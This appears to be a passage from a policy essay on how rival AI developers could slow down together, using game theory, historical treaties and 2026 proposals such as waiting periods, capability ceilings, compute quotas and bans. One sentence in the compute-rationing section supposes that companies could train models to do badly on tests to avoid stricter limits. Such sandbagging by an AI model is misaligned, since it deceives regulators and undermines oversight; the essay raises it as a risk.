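A policy of sabotage would depend on each side knowing what the other was doing. Satellites can't show that researchers have found a better algorithm, and by the time a project was plainly close to superintelligence, it might be too late to stop it. A state could miss a real bid for dominance, as Western governments missed the scale of Biopreparat for years, or react to one that didn't exist. During the missile gap, the United States responded to a false alarm by building missiles it didn't need. Under a policy of sabotage, it might have attacked a nuclear power that was bluffing.

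Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to provide much of the necessary information. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to secure American companies against Chinese spies. Better security would help protect the lead, but would also make it harder for China to confirm that those companies weren't attempting what it had threatened to attack.

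## What lets competitors slow down together

Rivals can hold each other back by agreement instead of by threatening each other's data centres. Some have done so, and the agreements that worked suggest which ones might last between AI developers.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked when developers would cooperate on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five factors. A developer is more likely to be careful if:

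- it trusts its rivals to be careful too (high trust)
- everyone gains more when all are careful (shared gains)
- it loses less if its rivals turn out to be careless (low exposure)
- it would gain less by rushing while they are careful (low advantage)
- everyone does worse when all rush (shared losses).

The earlier stag hunt shows roughly how much each factor matters. In that game, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will be careful too. The table shows how that threshold changes when one payoff changes by five points.

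| Change | Factor | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87% |
| Both careful: 55 each instead of 50 | Shared gains | 65% |
| Careful alone: 17 instead of 12 | Low exposure | 80% |
| Fast alone: 43 instead of 48 | Low advantage | 65% |
| Both fast: 20 each instead of 25 | Shared losses | 80% |

The table leaves out trust because trust is a developer's confidence that its rival will be careful, and the other four factors determine how much of that confidence the developer needs. Shared gains and low advantage help most here because a developer that is already fairly confident mostly expects outcomes in which the rival is careful.

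Trust is not enough in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, because a developer facing a careful rival gets a payoff 14 higher by hurrying than by being careful. Larger shared gains or a smaller advantage from speed must remove that difference before any promise can hold.

### Hockey players who wanted a rule

The economist Thomas Schelling began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with athletes who wanted someone to restrict them. In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, a Boston Bruins player, yet most professionals kept playing without helmets, many because they thought wearing one would put them at a disadvantage. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he went without one because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

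A hockey player who wore a helmet when his opponents didn't played at a slight disadvantage. If everyone wore one, nobody was at a disadvantage and everyone was safer. Players could therefore vote to require helmets without being hypocrites, even if none of them would wear one alone. Likewise, AI executives who call for a slowdown while releasing new models may not be hypocrites.

Schelling also asked how many people have to restrain themselves for them to be better off than if nobody did, even if no one else joins. On the lake with a thousand fish farms, the answer is 301. If 301 farms run filters and the other 699 pollute, each farm with a filter earns $1 a month, compared with nothing when everyone pollutes. A pact can therefore benefit its members without including every farm, though members are still tempted to leave because each polluter earns $301.

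The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, and the last player without one retired in 1997. Anyone in the arena could see who was wearing a helmet, and a helmet protected the player who wore it. An AI regulator would lack these advantages. An AI developer has more reason to cheat because most of the benefit of its precautions goes to other people.

### Restraint without a king

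The farmers on the lake needed a court or a King of the Lake to enforce their pact. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource can often enforce their own rules. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel forbade anyone to put more cows on the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. At Alanya, in Turkey, fishermen who had been fighting over the best spots drew lots for them each September and then moved along one spot every day. Anyone who cheated had to take a spot assigned to another fisherman, who would be there to object.

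Ostrom compared arrangements for sharing a resource that had lasted with ones that had failed. In those that lasted, people knew who was entitled to use the resource and had a say in the rules. The users, or monitors answerable to them, watched for cheating, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. She later tested some of this in the laboratory with James Walker and Roy Gardner. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), groups sharing a resource did much better once they could talk, even though nobody could enforce what they agreed. Groups that could also choose their own system of fines did better still.

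These findings weaken the claim that developers can't restrain themselves without a world government. It helps that there are only a few leading developers and that they watch each other closely. But new competitors can arrive at any time, and developers disagree about how much danger rushing adds, whereas every herder could see when a pasture was overgrazed. Törbel's families expected to share the pasture for generations, so even a small fine for a first offense could deter them, but it wouldn't deter a developer that expected to win soon.

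### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with non-member countries better than almost any other treaty. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but many other countries still used them. American producers feared more rules that would bind only them, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, publicly backed international limits.

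Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop buying products that contained them. Suppose a country saves 10 a year by staying out and earns 20 a year from exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs. If treaty members make up a quarter of its export market, staying out costs it 5 in lost sales, so it stays out. If they make up three quarters, staying out costs it 15, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders then lose its market too. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, is the usual example of a country that joined because of these trade limits.

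Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did. Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

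The treaty improved all five factors, but it began from an easier position than AI developers do. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites official American estimates that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or $3.6 trillion with the treaty. On those figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile whatever other countries did, so the United States wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes for CFCs. AI developers have no harmless substitute for a more capable model, and air samples can't reveal a secret training run.

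Trade limits could still work for AI if access to chips or customers depended on obeying a common rule. American chip controls currently give China no reason to accept such a rule, because China would face them whether or not it slowed down.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of "controls and audits". Each company must monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a committee of its board in charge of the results.

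The Accord is not legally enforceable, and the heads of several other companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

The Accord might improve only one of the five factors, trust, and probably not by much. Rivals learn almost nothing about a company's pace from an audit confirming that its controls work, and the company doesn't have to show them the report. The Accord sets no speed limit and no penalties, so the advantage of rushing is as large as before. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Ostrom's experiments suggest that talking can help even without enforcement. But participants in those experiments discussed how much each would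 take, and the Accord doesn't cover how fast each company will develop AI.

Evaluators who work inside a company could build more trust, because they can see unreleased models and what the company's computers are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing often depends on rivals noticing quickly when someone speeds up. For that to happen, the evaluators need permission to tell someone outside the company, and protection from the company they are judging. If it can replace an evaluator it dislikes, it has the kind of influence that issuers of securities had over Moody's before 2008. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to give evaluators this access, which would help if the law also specified who chooses the evaluators and who receives their findings.

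### A wait before building the successor

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation, including compulsory access. Developers would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. Common Dreams (2026) describes the last principle as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further.

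A law of this kind would lower exposure, since a developer that obeyed it would know that its American rivals had to obey it too. But it could increase the advantage of cheating. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a developer that secretly used it throughout a 90-day wait would end up 45 days ahead of an honest rival. If the model made research only 20% faster, the lead would be 15 days. Longer waits and better models therefore make cheating more tempting, so inspections and penalties would have to become stricter as the technology improved.

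Developers might also avoid the rule without breaking it. It covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could improve its models in many steps, each too small to count. When Lifland and his colleagues estimated the delay, they had to assume that the wait covered every small improvement, and they called this assumption generous.

Unlike most proposals, this one could be acceptable to developers that disagree about the danger. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect to lose very little by waiting. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposal is too weak, and told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

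Amodei would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while risk assessment is so undeveloped, but he would rather the government made them than the companies. Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A wrong approval could do the same harm as a wrong triple-A rating, because other people would rely on it and take less care.

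### A ceiling that rises

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with proof that people can still monitor what its models do.

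A ceiling would reduce the advantage of rushing more directly than a waiting period would. If every developer has to stop at the same level, one that gets there six weeks early gains only six weeks of sales before its rivals catch up. The effect is weaker if each developer may pass the ceiling as soon as its own safeguards are ready. Developers would then compete to satisfy the assessors first, which could lead to better safeguards or just to more pressure on the assessors.

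Any ceiling on capability needs a common measure. OpenAI proposes combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and it has decided to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

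The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Until it has those details, it gives a developer no more reason to trust its rivals than the Accord does.

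A joint slowdown also requires companies to agree with each other, and antitrust law may forbid that. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a promise by the leading developers to delay their products could easily look like one. Safety is a poor defence in such cases. An American engineering society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Courts also have reason to be suspicious of these pacts. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case.

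Congress could solve this antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for such a law. Without one, an agreement to share safety methods or use the same tests would be much safer legally than an agreement to slow down.

### Rationing computing power

The AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to slow development at home. The government would start with the simplest and move on to better but harder ones, choosing either the second or the third.

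| Option | Rule | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to running existing models for customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Fixed shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies may keep their best code out of research they have to publish |
| Older models | Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Inspectors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
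| Risk limit | No company may exceed a set level of risk, such as 1% a month | Assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure |

The fixed shares would leave only 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. Companies would also gain more from slowing down together, since they could earn money from most of the computing power they no longer used for research.

Companies could evade a safety quota by relabeling other research as safety work, and a regulator would struggle to tell, because much research fits both categories. Under this proposal, the regulator wouldn't have to distinguish them, because companies would publish the code and results of everything they did under the 25% quota, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used the quota to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. The quota would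 start at around 5%, in case this didn't work.

Companies could also pay an outside firm to produce training data with their models, count that firm as a customer and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. Companies might also train their models to do badly on tests to keep the government from tightening the limits. Inspectors might catch this, but only if they could see inside the company.

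The risk limit comes closest to what a regulator cares about, because it rewards any precaution that works, including ones that don't slow a company down. In the summer the group called it the best regime in principle, but by December it had published a post arguing that a risk limit was not the right way to pace development now. Even a limit of 1% a month is alarming, because with three companies at that limit, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42% after a year and a half. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

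An unfriendly government could misuse risk assessments to punish one company, which is harder to do with fixed shares that apply equally to all. But equal shares help whoever is ahead. A developer with four times as much computing power as its rival would still do four times as much research, so the rival would be unlikely to catch up. A ceiling on capability would favour the rival. Developers may therefore agree that they should slow down but disagree about how, because each method divides the gains differently.

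Compliance costs can also protect big companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, argued on a panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller firms most. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power largely avoid this problem. Wariness is reasonable when the leading companies ask for regulation, but the ozone treaty worked even though DuPont stood to gain from it.

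### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is meant to correct the externality by making developers compensate the people they harm. Rushing then becomes less profitable, whatever a developer's rivals do. A company can't excuse its carelessness by saying that everyone else was careless too. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug companies supplied radios.

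Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. A company can't pay out more than it is worth. Lawsuits, like market punishment, also fail after the worst disasters and when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model. Even if liability worked perfectly, developers would still compete for the prize, and in Gan's scenario that competition alone produced a 33% chance of catastrophe.

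Two bills would make it easier to sue after an AI agent hacks someone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Liability works best for this kind of harm, because it happens quickly and the victim is still there to sue.

### A ban, and what Congress might pass

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would remove the prize AI developers are racing for by permanently banning superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban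 Superintelligent AI* (2026).

A ban that American companies expected to be enforced would change their incentives more than any other proposal, because the first company to build the banned system would lose everything. But it is hard to define what to ban. The bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A court might decide that some existing models already qualify. Developers would also have a strong incentive to argue that their next model fell just short of the definition. The ban would apply only in the United States, although the bill would make it American policy to seek similar bans in other countries.

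Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

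A less drastic bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a better chance of passing. It would require independent audits and reports of safety incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which exempts small companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it to let stronger state laws stand and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't accepted the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

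The FRONTIER Act would mostly improve trust. As its sponsors have described it, the act contains no waiting period and no limit on research, so outside an emergency, a developer that passed every audit could still race.

The companies' lobbying will show how much they want a rule that binds them all. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Such a bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override the veto.
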